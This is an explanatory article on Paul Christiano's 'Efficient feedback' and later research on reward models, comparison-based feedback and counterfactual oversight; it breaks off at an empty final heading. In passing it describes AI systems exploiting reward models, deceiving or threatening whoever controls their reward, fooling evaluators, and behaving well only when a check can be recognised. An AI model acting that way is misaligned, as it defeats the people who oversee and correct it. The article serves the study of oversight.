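# Efficient feedback: Paul Christiano on training AI with scarce human oversight

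## Why human feedback costs more than labelled data

"Efficient feedback" is a 2015 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how to train a machine learning system on human judgments of its behaviour when every judgment takes some of a person's time. It appeared on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a series of speculations about designing safe and efficient AI, which he wrote with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Christiano finished a doctorate in 2017 and then worked on OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

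Christiano used "AI control" to mean the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. His essay *Scalable AI control*, from the same blog, defines the aim more precisely as shrinking the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can pursue other ones. Such a gap could open if engineers became very good at building systems that maximise simple, measurable objectives, but no such objective matched human values. Most researchers now call this problem alignment, and "AI control" has taken on a narrower meaning. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses the term for methods, such as monitoring or a kill switch, of restraining a system that acts against human interests.

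Much of machine learning depends on labels, which are correct answers attached to inputs, like the word "cat" attached to a photograph of a cat. People write the labels once, and any number of models can learn from them. Feedback is a human judgment of something a particular system produced, such as a score for an answer. Systems usually learn from scores through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to get higher rewards in future. The part of the system that chooses what to do or say is called its policy.

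### A system that answers questions

Christiano's running example is a system that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an acceptable answer. In 2015, the most common approach was to have people write answers to many questions and then train the system to reproduce them. In "Efficient feedback" (2015), he objects that this discards almost all the structure of the task. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the stored answer is two sentences about scattered light. A correct explanation in different words gets no credit, the same as an irrelevant one. Engineers can give partial credit for resemblance to the stored answer, or store several answers to each question, but both fixes still miss many good answers and need a lot of tuning for each subject.

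Imitation also forces the system to answer as a person would. A machine might be clearest in stiff, formulaic language that a person writing model answers would never use. It might lack some common sense that every human has and do best to say so, but no human answer will show it how. It also won't learn to outperform the people it copies in subjects that are easy for it. *Scalable AI control* gives a similar example from driving. Human drivers take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a car trained to copy them will learn the same delay, however good the learning algorithm.

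Conversation adds another difficulty, because the system's own answers change what users ask next. Users may ask for clarifications that people rarely ask of each other, or explain in detail what the system just got wrong. A database of human questions and answers contains few exchanges like these, so a system trained on it is poorly prepared for them.

Scoring the system's own answers addresses all of these problems. Someone asks a question, the system answers, and a person rates the result. Any good answer can earn a high score, whatever its wording and whether or not a human would have written it, and the questions can come from real conversations with the system. Telling a good answer from a bad one also takes less skill than writing a good one, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as a core reason why human comparisons of answers work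 so well as training data.

Human ratings are hard to reuse on another model because each one applies to a particular answer to a question, and in a large space of possible answers a second model will seldom produce the same ones. The old ratings remain true, but they cover mistakes the new model may not make and miss the ones it does. The same thing happens within a single training run. As the policy changes, it stops giving the answers that people rated last week and starts giving others, so the raters have to keep working. Researchers call data drawn from a system's current behaviour on-policy data, and Lambert's textbook lists the need for it and the cost of collection as the two main challenges of preference data today.

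Old feedback keeps some value. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, distinguishes "offline" training on human preferences, which uses only a stored set of comparisons, from "online" training, which keeps collecting new ones. Developers would have no use for the offline form if stored comparisons were worthless to a new model. But feedback still goes out of date in a way that labels for photographs of cats mostly do not, so a weaker version of Christiano's point holds.

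### What the judgments cost

If training a question-answering system takes a million scored answers and a person needs one minute to score each, the scoring would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. If the system could learn from scores on only one answer in a thousand, the work would take about 17 hours. People have to score answers again for every new model, whereas a million stored labels could be reused for the next model with no further human work.

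The figures are invented, but real examples exist. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small language model to write thousand-word stories, with a larger language model standing in for a human expert and scoring the output directly. They used up to roughly 100,000 judgments and described the method as impractical for real training. A person who read each story in four minutes would need more than three working years to judge 100,000 of them, for one model and one task. The online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

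Christiano had a particular use in mind, which he called counterfactual oversight. A human reviews a small random share of decisions, and the system acts on its prediction of the human's judgment in every case. But he thought the problem was wider. In another post, *Research directions in AI control*, he lists efficient use of human feedback as one of four promising research directions and warns that the shortage of feedback may be a serious bottleneck.

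### From cost to safety

Christiano argues that the problem is worth working on because cheaper feedback helps safety. More human interaction during training tends to make a system easier to control, but it is expensive, which favours methods that use less of it. Cheaper feedback makes the interactive methods more competitive.

The argument depends most on the claim about interaction, which is also its least supported claim. Christiano states it as his opinion and adds that several approaches to control he has seen depend heavily on interaction, but he does not argue the point at length. *Scalable AI control* provides material for a fuller argument. A capable system with a simple objective will pursue that objective even where it departs from what its makers wanted, and a person watching the system can object to behaviour that the objective failed to rule out.

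Yet that essay also contains the best counterexample. Christiano imagines a user with a button that delivers reward whenever the system does a task well. If the system plans parties better than the user can, the user will reward plans that look good, even if they aren't. A system that seeks only the reward may also deceive or threaten the person holding the button. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a 2017 case similar to the first, milder failure. A robot hand was merely in front of a ball, but the human evaluator believed it had grasped the ball and gave it positive feedback. More judgments like this would have reinforced the mistake. Interaction helps when the judge can tell good behaviour from bad. The argument depends on this condition, but "Efficient feedback" doesn't state it.

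The claim that interaction is expensive is much easier to defend, though it applies to fewer tasks than it did in 2015. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a result by comparing it with a known answer or running tests, and developers now train models on such checks at great scale without a human scoring each attempt. Ye and Benton start from this and focus on the remaining tasks, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy and alignment research, where no program can check whether the work is good. They expect expert supervision of these tasks to grow more expensive as models improve and their output becomes more complex. The premise therefore holds best for tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot, which are also the tasks where one would most want a person involved.

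Christiano argues that expense pushes developers towards methods with less human involvement. His evidence is that the cost of human data was already obstructing research on AI control, which he takes as a sign that the same pressure operates elsewhere. This is decent evidence about small research groups, but large companies pay for human preference data, and training on it has become a standard step in making a language model. So expense has not eliminated interactive training, but it does limit how much human judgment each model receives. The problem is worse where AI systems produce work in bulk. AI systems doing research, for example, can write code and run experiments faster than people can review them, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how human oversight could keep up. Ye and Benton had addressed a version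 of that problem some months earlier, but they used a model in place of the human.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion needs qualifying. Cheaper feedback makes products more capable as well as safer. Christiano saw this overlap as an advantage because it gave ordinary machine learning researchers a reason to join in, but it also means that companies would have done much of this work without considering safety, so a safety researcher's effort adds less. There is also a risk that researchers will make feedback cheaper by removing the person altogether, which the argument does not support.

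### Apprenticeship and explanation

Christiano wanted researchers to study the problem in settings that matter for control, and he described two. One is apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task by imitating an expert. He had proposed extensions of it, such as having the system imitate a human who works with AI assistants, and some of these require feedback during training. But even plain imitation may require asking the human about situations that the learner's own actions lead to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which he cited on this point, analyses what happens when the human isn't asked about those situations.

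Let ε be the chance that the learner errs at a given step in situations an expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If errors did not affect one another, the learner would make about Tε of them. But a single error can put it in a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow and may err at every remaining step. There are T steps at which this can happen, each with probability ε, and each time can lead to up to T errors, so the average total is at most T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, this bound is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect one another.

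The solution is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be repaired, which makes the guarantee no better than before.

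In one experiment, a learner had to steer a car in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad driver falls off. A learner trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger let the learner drive, collected the expert's steering for the images the learner encountered, and retrained it on all the data gathered so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the learner never fell off. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A learner that only imitated it kept getting stuck against obstacles, but one trained with DAgger learned to get free. The gain was much smaller in reading handwritten words, where the learner's earlier guesses make up only a small part of what it sees next. Accuracy per character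 rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. On-policy data, which is collected while the learner itself acts, is most useful when a system's actions strongly affect what it sees next, as in a long conversation.

These experiments also show why it matters how long each judgment takes. The learner steered five times a second and each lap gave about 1,000 data points, so an expert responding in real time would need about fifty minutes to cover 15 laps. At a minute per judgment, as in the question-answering illustration, the same number of judgments would take 250 hours.

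Christiano's other test domain was training a system to explain its own behaviour. He knew of no work that used human-supplied data for this, and he suspected that expense was the main reason. Stored examples seem especially inadequate here because the space of possible explanations is enormous, the kind needed may depend on the system, and a machine's explanations may look nothing like a human's. People would therefore have to judge what each system produces. Cheaper judgments would make this affordable, but people might still be unable to tell a true account of a system's workings from one that merely sounds right.

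Christiano expected this research to overlap with existing work on learning from scarce data, with some differences of emphasis. Researchers in that field usually assume that labels are scarce, while he assumed that ordinary labelled data is plentiful but judgments about the system being trained are scarce. He also wanted researchers to try different kinds of feedback and keep whatever worked best, whereas studies usually fix the form of the question in advance. He preferred methods that do not depend on the details of one algorithm and that become more efficient as algorithms improve.

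Christiano proposes three remedies. Developers can train a second model, which he calls an evaluator, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions to train the system. They can use active learning, which means asking people to judge the cases where a judgment is likely to be most informative. Or they can use semi-supervised learning, which combines the few cases people have judged with the many they haven't.

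## Training a model to predict human ratings

The first remedy in "Efficient feedback" is to train an evaluator to predict human ratings, so that people only have to rate a small share of the system's output. In the question-answering example, people rate some of the system's answers, and the evaluator learns from these ratings to estimate the ratings of other answers. The system then answers many more questions, the evaluator scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system's policy to earn higher scores. People keep rating a sample of the new answers, so the evaluator and the policy learn in parallel. Researchers now call this kind of evaluator a reward model, because its predictions serve as the reward.

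A reward model makes old ratings more useful. A new system will seldom repeat an answer that someone has already rated, but the reward model can estimate a rating for whatever the new system produces. It learns to do this by taking rated answers as inputs and using their ratings as labels. However, its estimates are most reliable for answers similar to the rated ones, and a policy keeps moving away from those during training. Christiano called the approach very straightforward in a sense, but suspected that it would be hard to make it work well.

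### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Christiano wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give each answer an absolute score or judge which of several answers is better. He saw one advantage in comparisons, which is that they stay valid as the rater's standards rise, as they should when the system improves. Suppose a rater gives early answers between 1 and 4 out of 10, and a few weeks later nearly every answer deserves a 9. To keep telling good answers from better ones, the rater has to become stricter and give a 5 to answers that would once have earned a 9, which contradicts the earlier scores.

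He gives a fuller argument in another essay from the same blog, *Optimizing with comparisons*. When he imagines himself as the rater, he often has no absolute sense of how good an option is, because his opinion depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done. For scores to reward small improvements, he would have to respond to slight differences in quality while staying extremely consistent from one judgment to the next, and it is hard to do both. Random error in two separate scores also blurs the difference between them. He expected comparisons to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad. A rater might give them all the lowest score but still be able to pick the better of two.

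Comparisons, unlike scores, can be circular. A person might prefer answer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is shorter, so no answer is best. Christiano's solution is to treat the comparison as a game in which two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer the person prefers wins. If training converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium, which in this case means giving each answer a third of the time. No single answer reliably beats that mixture, and Christiano thought this was good enough for most of the uses he had in mind, even if raters never indicate how strongly they prefer one answer.

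### From comparisons to rewards

Two years after the post, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system of this kind for simulated robots and video games. The paper shares its first author and its central idea with "Efficient feedback" but does not cite it, and the researchers credit the basic approach to work that Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014. Three processes run at once, none waiting for the others to finish:

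1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

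To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule connecting rewards, which are numbers, with choices. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If a and b are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for clips A and B, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

When the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent with a difference of 1, 88 percent with a difference of 2, and 95 percent with a difference of 3. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds that one beats the other.

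Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model had put A ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is plainly better, so the researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random. Without this allowance, a mistake on a pair that the model had put 10 apart would add a penalty of about 10. With it, the penalty is about 3, and the mistake distorts the model much less.

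Only the difference between a and b appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every reward wouldn't change the result. The researchers rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread. Raters therefore never have to maintain an absolute scale, the difficulty that had worried Christiano. But the formula gives each clip a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, its best fit would give all three the same reward.

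### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the main experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The researchers used the task's real reward only to measure the policy's performance, not to train it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the real reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also tried artificial comparisons, which always favoured the clip with the higher real reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as these to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because of a helpful instruction to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

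People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, and the results were mixed. The policy improved substantially on most games. But on Qbert it never got past the first level when it learned from human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human judgments worked better than the real reward did with the same kind of learning algorithm. A policy exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any real reward, but the raters gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

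The method was most useful where no reward function existed. One of the simulated robots learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A formula for a good backflip is hard to write, and a person can't easily demonstrate one with a robot's body, but almost anyone can pick the better of two attempts. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and hired contractors might have been less attentive and needed more time.

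Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while renting computers for the training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion was reasonable for judgments that anyone can make in a few seconds. If each comparison took an expert half an hour, the same 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and human labor would again cost far more than computing.

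The researchers also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons than from scores. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to learn. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The scores in this test were the true totals, calculated by the computer, so the test did not measure the inconsistency of human scores, which was Christiano's main concern. The researchers' only evidence on that point was their own experience that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

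The model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues proposed a general research programme for alignment based on the same two steps of learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it.

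### How a policy exploits the reward model

The main objection to this approach is that a policy trained to get high scores from a reward model will learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. This can happen even when the reward model is usually right.

In an invented example, a policy writes three kinds of story equally often. An expert would give the first kind 50 points, the second 100 and the third 20, for an average of about 57. The reward model correctly ranks the third kind last but wrongly prefers the first to the second. Training on its scores makes the policy write more of the first kind and less of the third, and the average score from the reward model rises throughout. The expert's average also rises at first, reaching 60 when the proportions are 4 to 2 to 1. If training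 continues, the first kind replaces the second as well, and the expert's average falls towards 50, below where it started.

Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the real reward, and the policy was trained to maximise that part. To address this, they collected comparisons throughout training, so that people judged the policy's current behaviour. They halved the rate of collection each time the length of training doubled. In the story example, an expert looking at a few new stories at the 4 to 2 to 1 stage would prefer the second kind and could correct the reward model before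 quality fell.

### Testing fresh feedback on language models

Ye and Benton tested this remedy on language models in 2026, aiming to use as few expert judgments as possible. In the story-writing task, a small model called Qwen3-8B wrote the stories and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. In both tasks, the expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece of work and then scored it. The reward model started as a copy of the model being trained, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

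To set a ceiling, they trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of this gain other methods could recover with less feedback from the expert. Simply giving the weak model the expert's grading instructions and using it as the reward model recovered 8 percent of the gain for stories and 39 percent for plans. Even these results required occasional checks by the expert to decide when to stop training, because over-optimisation set in within a few hundred steps.

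The researchers tried two main ways of improving the reward model with fresh feedback. One was to change its instructions, for example by adding a marking guide based on the expert's critiques of ten pieces of work. The other was fine-tuning, or further training, until the model could reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

| Task | Method | Share of gain recovered | Expert judgments, compared with direct training |
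|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | New instructions | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, small budget | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, large budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | New instructions | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

New instructions saved the most feedback but did not help much. For research plans, they did no better than the expert's original grading instructions. For stories, the first marking guide helped, but later ones added almost nothing despite drawing on fresh critiques. These runs used most of their expert judgments to check for over-optimisation and choose between versions of the instructions.

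Fine-tuning worked much better. If a person read the stories, needing one-twentieth as many judgments would cut the work from more than three years to about two months, while needing a third as many would still leave more than a year. But writing a detailed critique takes longer than choosing a number, so the person's time would fall by less than the number of judgments.

The critiques seem to be essential. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model for stories to predict only the expert's scores, with as much data as in the large-budget runs, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Each update brought the reward model back into agreement with the expert, but only briefly, so fresh feedback was not enough to prevent the failure. A plausible explanation is that a low score doesn't show what was wrong with a story, so the model may attach the score to some incidental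 feature that the policy can then exploit. But the reward model trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the one trained on scores gave only a number, so the reasoning may account for some of the difference. The experiment also used absolute scores, and a reward model trained on comparisons might have been harder to over-optimise.

In a further test, the researchers showed the reward model the expert's critique of a story, had it write its own assessment with that help, and then trained it to produce the same assessment without the help. This recovered about 80 percent of the gain whether or not the reward model had also seen the expert's score, so the scores were unnecessary. That is encouraging for work with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to grade it out of 100.

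### How far to trust a reward model

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to tell how long a reward model would stay useful. Their starting point was an approximation for a small step of training:

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × reward model's margin).

The margin is the reward model's score for a piece of work minus its average score for the same task, and η is a positive number that depends on the step size. In the three-story example, if the reward model's scores are one point apart, the margins start at +1, 0 and −1. The average product is then (50 + 0 − 20) / 3, or 10, so training helps. When the proportions reach 4 to 2 to 1, the average product is zero, and further training makes the stories worse.

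The approximation implies that training helps as long as the reward model's scores agree with the expert's more than they disagree on the policy's current work. In the experiments, this agreement fell as training went on, and it fell faster with reward models that were easier to exploit. It was an imperfect warning, because the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the agreement was still positive. Measuring it cleanly also took on the order of a thousand expert judgments. Early detection matters because the researchers found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

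They acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and two sets of models, ran each method once or twice, and used a language model where a real project would use a person. The last limit matters most, because a person's preferences may be harder to learn. *TIGER* (2026) reports an experiment in which two PhD researchers and three language models rated research ideas, and reward models were trained on each rater's preferences. The reward models could learn human taste in research, but a language model's ratings were a poor substitute for a person's. A reward model trained on a researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's choice between two ideas 77 percent of the time for one researcher and 80 percent for the other, compared with about 92 percent for two of the three language models. Reward models trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's choices about 75 percent of the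 time, while those trained on a language model's ratings predicted the researchers' choices only 46 to 67 percent of the time.

Models seem to be particularly weak at judging safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found that the best model they tested agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, give or take about 10 points. The estimated figure for other researchers was 77 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The reward model in the research-planning task learned to predict what Opus 4.5 would approve of, and an experienced alignment researcher might well have ranked the same plans differently.

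## Choosing which decisions a human reviews

A reward model lets people judge fewer cases, but developers still have to choose which ones. If a system makes ten million decisions a day and reviewers have time for 100, the developers can pick the 100 at random or use active learning, as "Efficient feedback" advises. But Christiano's proposal for overseeing powerful systems relies on random choice, because random reviews also give evidence about the decisions that nobody reviews.

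### Counterfactual oversight

Christiano described the random method in *Human in counterfactual loop*, another essay on his AI control blog. It has four steps:

1. The system faces a decision that calls for human judgment, such as whether to buy an asset.
2. It predicts what a human would say after reviewing the case, and acts on that prediction.
3. A biased coin decides whether a human really reviews the case. In Christiano's example it comes up heads 0.001 percent of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
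4. If the coin comes up heads, a human studies the case and gives a judgment, perhaps long after the system has acted. The system learns from the judgment to make better predictions.

The essay puts the coin flip before the prediction, while a companion essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, puts it after the decision. The order doesn't matter as long as the system can't predict the result of the flip. "Counterfactual" refers to the tails cases, where the system acts on its prediction of what a human would have said if asked.

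Under this arrangement, a person or even a whole committee can spend hours reviewing a choice that the machine made in seconds. Engineers also don't have to write down every goal in advance. A trading system with the rule "buy anything likely to cost more tomorrow" might buy an asset that a court is about to freeze. A system that predicts a human's objections can avoid the purchase even if nobody wrote a rule against it.

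A good enough predictor would need very few reviews. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen a box dropped. Christiano still kept the probability of review above zero, because weaker systems need the examples and because a person who reviews decisions very rarely will forget how to do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a summary of his $50,000 grant to study the idea, lists two unsolved problems. The system may predict the human wrongly, and some decisions may be too complex for a human to judge unaided.

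### What random review guarantees

Developers usually collect training data before deploying a system, so the data can go out of date or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in real use. Under counterfactual oversight, the training data is a random sample of real use. Christiano argues that if the system can't predict which cases people will review, the reviewed and unreviewed cases can't differ noticeably, so a system that behaves well on the reviewed cases must also behave well on the rest. A staged test doesn't provide this assurance, because a system that recognises the test can behave well during it and badly afterwards.

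The guarantee concerns averages, and more reviews make it stronger. At 100 reviews a day, reviewers see 36,500 decisions a year. If they find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 12,000. A system that makes ten million decisions a day could still make up to about 800 errors daily within that limit.

The coin also has to stay unpredictable. If reviewers only looked at decisions made during office hours, a system could learn to behave differently at night. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, and he thought the scheme was more than most applications required. He valued it as evidence that a very robust solution exists that takes fairly few resources.

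The system must also not influence the judgments it predicts. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an essay that restates Christiano's idea in the language of machine learning, recommends isolating the system's output until the human has answered, because people who see a prediction in advance can help make it true. Isolation is easy for a pure prediction but harder for a decision the system has already carried out. If the decision's visible results mislead reviewers, they will approve of it, and the guarantee then means only that the unreviewed decisions would have looked equally good. The essay also warns that a system may behave very badly while still adjusting to new circumstances.

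### Rare disasters

Random review finds common errors quickly. If a system makes ten million decisions a day and humans review one in 100,000, an error that affected every decision would come up for review within about 15 minutes on average. But a disastrous error that occurs once in a million decisions would happen ten times a day, and reviewers would see it only about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. By then it would have happened about 100,000 times. The reviewed and unreviewed cases are just as similar as Christiano says, but the sample is too small to reliably include rare, disastrous errors.

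One reply is to punish errors more heavily when reviewers are less likely to catch them. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed this for a related problem, in which a supervisor can check only a small part of the evidence. His example is an AI system that writes an essay using a library so large that the supervisor can compare the essay with only a few books when looking for plagiarism. If a forbidden action earns a reward g, the supervisor detects it with probability p, and the penalty is c/p, then the expected reward is

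g − p × (c/p) = g − c.

This is negative whenever c is greater than g, no matter how small p is. In the disaster example, p is 0.00001, so the penalty for a forbidden action worth one point must be more than 100,000 points.

The proposal assumes that the system understands the penalty correctly. A system that learned only from rewards it had received would go 27 years, on average, before receiving its first penalty. The penalty also deters only actions that the system knows are forbidden, so it can't prevent honest mistakes, such as wrongly predicting human judgment.

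Saunders also describes side effects. A system trained to avoid accidental plagiarism might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer existing books could match its essay. It would also have an incentive to choose actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect. He suggests scaling each action's penalty to a cautious estimate of the chance of detection, which would reduce these problems but not remove them.

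Christiano's later answer, in *Low-stakes alignment*, was to restrict the problem to situations in which no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before it does irreversible harm. His goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a fixed multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause if the system behaves well from then on, k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions.

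If that multiple is 1 and k is 100, the loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000ρ, or an average of 0.1ρ per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, the bound on the average falls to 0.01ρ, so early mistakes matter less as the system keeps learning. But if a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

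Christiano derives the bound by adding up the cost of each decision, assuming that developers can measure those costs perfectly. He then uses a known result about gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model during training. The result holds for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Neural networks are not convex, so he considers the bound reasonable to expect for them but can't prove it.

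By restricting the proposal to low-stakes decisions, Christiano accepts the objection about rare disasters. He divides alignment roughly into low-stakes decisions and the handling of catastrophes, and says that he doesn't quite know how to formulate the second part. The restriction also narrows his original proposal. *Human in counterfactual loop* begins with systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or make war, and even suggests that counterfactual oversight could answer common human-rights objections to autonomous weapons if the system predicted people's considered judgments better than a human could. Firing a weapon is irreversible, and few people would call it a low-stakes decision.

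Low stakes alone don't make a system safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the steps, and reviewing more steps would not help.

### Asking where reward models disagree

Random review is bad at finding rare errors because nearly all the decisions reviewed are routine. Suppose that a screening program flags 1,000 of the ten million daily decisions, including nine of the ten errors. Reviewers who check 100 of the flagged decisions at random each day will find about nine errors every ten days, instead of one every 27 years. Few screening programs will be that good, but even a much worse one would find more of these errors than random review.

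To train a reward model, researchers often look for cases where the predictions of several reward models differ. These models form an ensemble, trained with small differences in data or starting point. Suppose three of them estimate the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B. If all three estimates are 90 percent, asking a person will probably add little information. If the estimates are 10, 50 and 90 percent, at least two are wrong, and a person's choice will help show which.

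A single model can't make this distinction reliably. It might estimate 50 percent because it has seen too few similar cases or because people are divided, and if people are divided, another judgment won't help much. An ensemble can tell these cases apart, since its members tend to disagree when data is lacking and to agree on 50 percent when people are divided. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses both signals. It requests feedback on prompts where the ensemble's members disagree about which answer is best, and discards pairs of answers to which the individual models give close to even odds.

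### Conflicting results

The evidence is mixed on whether selecting decisions for review works better than choosing them at random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 study of robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of models disagreed most. When they tested this against random choice, using artificial comparisons, choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called their method a crude approximation and said it would be better to estimate how much each answer would improve the system's later decisions.

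The most favourable result comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters on comparisons between its answers. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best method matched the performance that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000. Two changes contributed to this:

- **Online learning.** The offline method collected every comparison from the original model's answers before training began. The online method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. It also added a small positive number to each training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed.
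- **Choosing the comparisons.** For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The plain online method asked about a random pair. The best method asked about the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most.

Online learning with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs with active learning improved the results further. The tenfold saving comes from both changes together, so it overstates what active learning achieves alone.

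A reward model simulated all the human feedback and also scored the final results. It was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million comparisons, their method would match offline training on a billion, but they got this thousandfold saving by extending two fitted curves. A billion comparisons is 5,000 times as many as they used.

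Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting examples over choosing them at random. They compared random choice with two other ways of deciding which pieces of work, along with the expert's critiques, to put in the reward model's instructions. One picked the work that the reward model scored least consistently when it graded each piece ten times. The other picked the work on which the reward model and the expert disagreed most, which saves no expert time because the expert has to judge everything first. Neither made the reward model agree with the expert more than random choice did, either at the start or after further training. Two sets of instructions written from the same examples differed more than the three methods did on average.

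Other recent results are closer to Ye and Benton's. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on four language models with up to seven billion parameters and found little or no consistent gain over random choice. Selection also made each round of training about 20 times slower. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random choice. *Learn More with Less* (2026) reports that training on the mathematics problems a model was least certain about worked no better than training on random ones. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs of clips brought a modest gain, but random choice achieved most of the possible performance, and the amount of behaviour shown in each clip mattered more.

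### Why the results differ

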